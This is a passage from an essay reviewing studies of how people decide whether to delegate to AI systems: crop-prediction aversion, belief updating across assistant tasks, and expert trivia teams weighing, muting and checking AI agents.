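Nobody could beat the AI on these crops in the long run, so every figure should have been 100%. When the AI was accurate on both crops and the variation was small, people's predictions for the easy crop were off by an average of 7.8 units, and the AI's by 2.5. Each unit of error lost them one coin, so keeping the decision lost them about 5 coins, or 38 pence, if that round determined their bonus.

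The AI's errors on the hard crop made people less willing to use it for the easy one, although its predictions for the easy crop were just as good. For the hard crop, the small drop from 78% to 73% could be due to chance, but the rise from 71% to 82%, which surprised the researchers, probably isn't. Participants in that group said they were more confident in the AI's predictions for the hard crop when it did badly on the easy one. They may have compared its two records, so that a poor one made the other look better.

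It is sometimes reasonable to judge a system's ability at one task by its performance on another. A system that makes silly errors in arithmetic may well make them in accounting. But these participants had already seen 30 of the AI's predictions for each crop, so its record on the other crop should have added little information.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked how people's beliefs about an assistant's accuracy change. Each of 240 people did ten rounds of three tasks in random order. A simulated assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then learned the right answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next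 time.

People carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next task about 3 points higher. Part of this could be because some people are more optimistic than others. But the assistant's accuracy on one task also predicted people's starting estimate for the next, and the random order makes that hard to explain by optimism alone. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, because a new user has reason to expect a system that does well at one task to do well at others.

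The slow learning within each task is clearer evidence of a mistake. By Bayes' rule, a person's estimate *b* should change after each answer by

$$\frac{x - b}{n + t}$$

where *x* is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, *t* is the number of answers seen so far, and *n* measures how firmly she held her initial belief. Biswas and colleagues worked out *n* by asking people beforehand how a single right or wrong answer would change their minds. For example, if *b* is 50% and *n* is 4, one right answer should raise the estimate to 60%. On average, people moved only about half as far as they should have, which here would mean 55%.

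When people's estimate of the assistant's accuracy rose by 10 points, their odds of handing over the decision rose by about 21%. When their confidence in their own ability rose by 10 points, those odds fell by about 14%. People were therefore comparing the assistant with themselves, as the rule for handing over requires. But their estimates lagged behind the evidence, so they would tend to rely on a bad assistant for too long and be slow to start using a good one.

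### Experts and AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied skilled people with something to win. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 matches with help from 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each team chose two agents per round, knowing them only by nicknames. The matches tested both handing a decision to an agent without seeing its answer and checking an agent's answer before using it.

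In the first part of each round, a moderator read out a question whose clues got easier as it went on, and any player or agent could interrupt to answer. A right answer earned 10 points, and a wrong interruption lost 5 and barred the rest of the team from answering. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. One team did so immediately after its agent interrupted with 90% confidence to answer "Willy Wonka" when the correct answer was Christ.

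An agent gains points on average by interrupting if it is right more than a third of the time. The agents were wrong 29.4% of the time and the humans 20.0%, so a typical agent was worth leaving unmuted if nobody else knew the answer. Muting it could still help, because its teammates might have answered correctly if it had waited.

Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on, and together these teams gained 79% of what they could have gained with perfect foresight. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the ideal moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. Some delay was unavoidable, because a team has to see mistakes before it can know that an agent is unreliable. The early decisions were further off, coming almost ten questions too soon on average.

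In the second part, teams agreed on an answer, saw their two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

| Who answers | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Team before seeing the agents' answers | 42.8% |
| One of its agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better agent on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team after seeing the agents' answers | 81.7% |

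Teams used the advice very well overall. They abandoned a right answer for an agent's wrong one 1.7% of the time, and failed to adopt an available right answer 3.9% of the time. They did much worse when one agent repeated their own wrong answer and the other agent was right, missing the right answer 64.5% of the time. (The abstract of the final version that Gor and colleagues published in July 2026 gives slightly lower figures: 1.5%, 3.7% and 60.7%.)

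Gor and colleagues attribute those misses to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But siding with the majority is often sensible, because trivia questions have many possible wrong answers and two independent sources rarely make the same mistake. The 64.5% covers only cases where the majority was wrong, so we can't tell from it whether the teams followed majorities too often.

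Agreement among the agents was the most useful signal the teams had. It was the most common reason observers noted for teams revising their answers, and those revisions were always right. Revisions based on the players' own knowledge were right 92.4% of the time. Those based on the agents' confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time, because 90% confidence from one agent could mean something different from 90% from another.

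Players could sometimes check an answer almost instantly. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the team and its other agent answered nitrogen. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the correct answer is element 7, which is nitrogen. The team kept its answer.

With practice, teams got better at choosing between agents that disagreed. They picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% of the time by the end. They were also 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an agent's explanation cited specific clues from the question. However, players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording, while the best signs that an agent was right were that it had understood the question and reasoned coherently. Judging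 reasoning takes longer than verifying a quotation and often requires knowing the subject.
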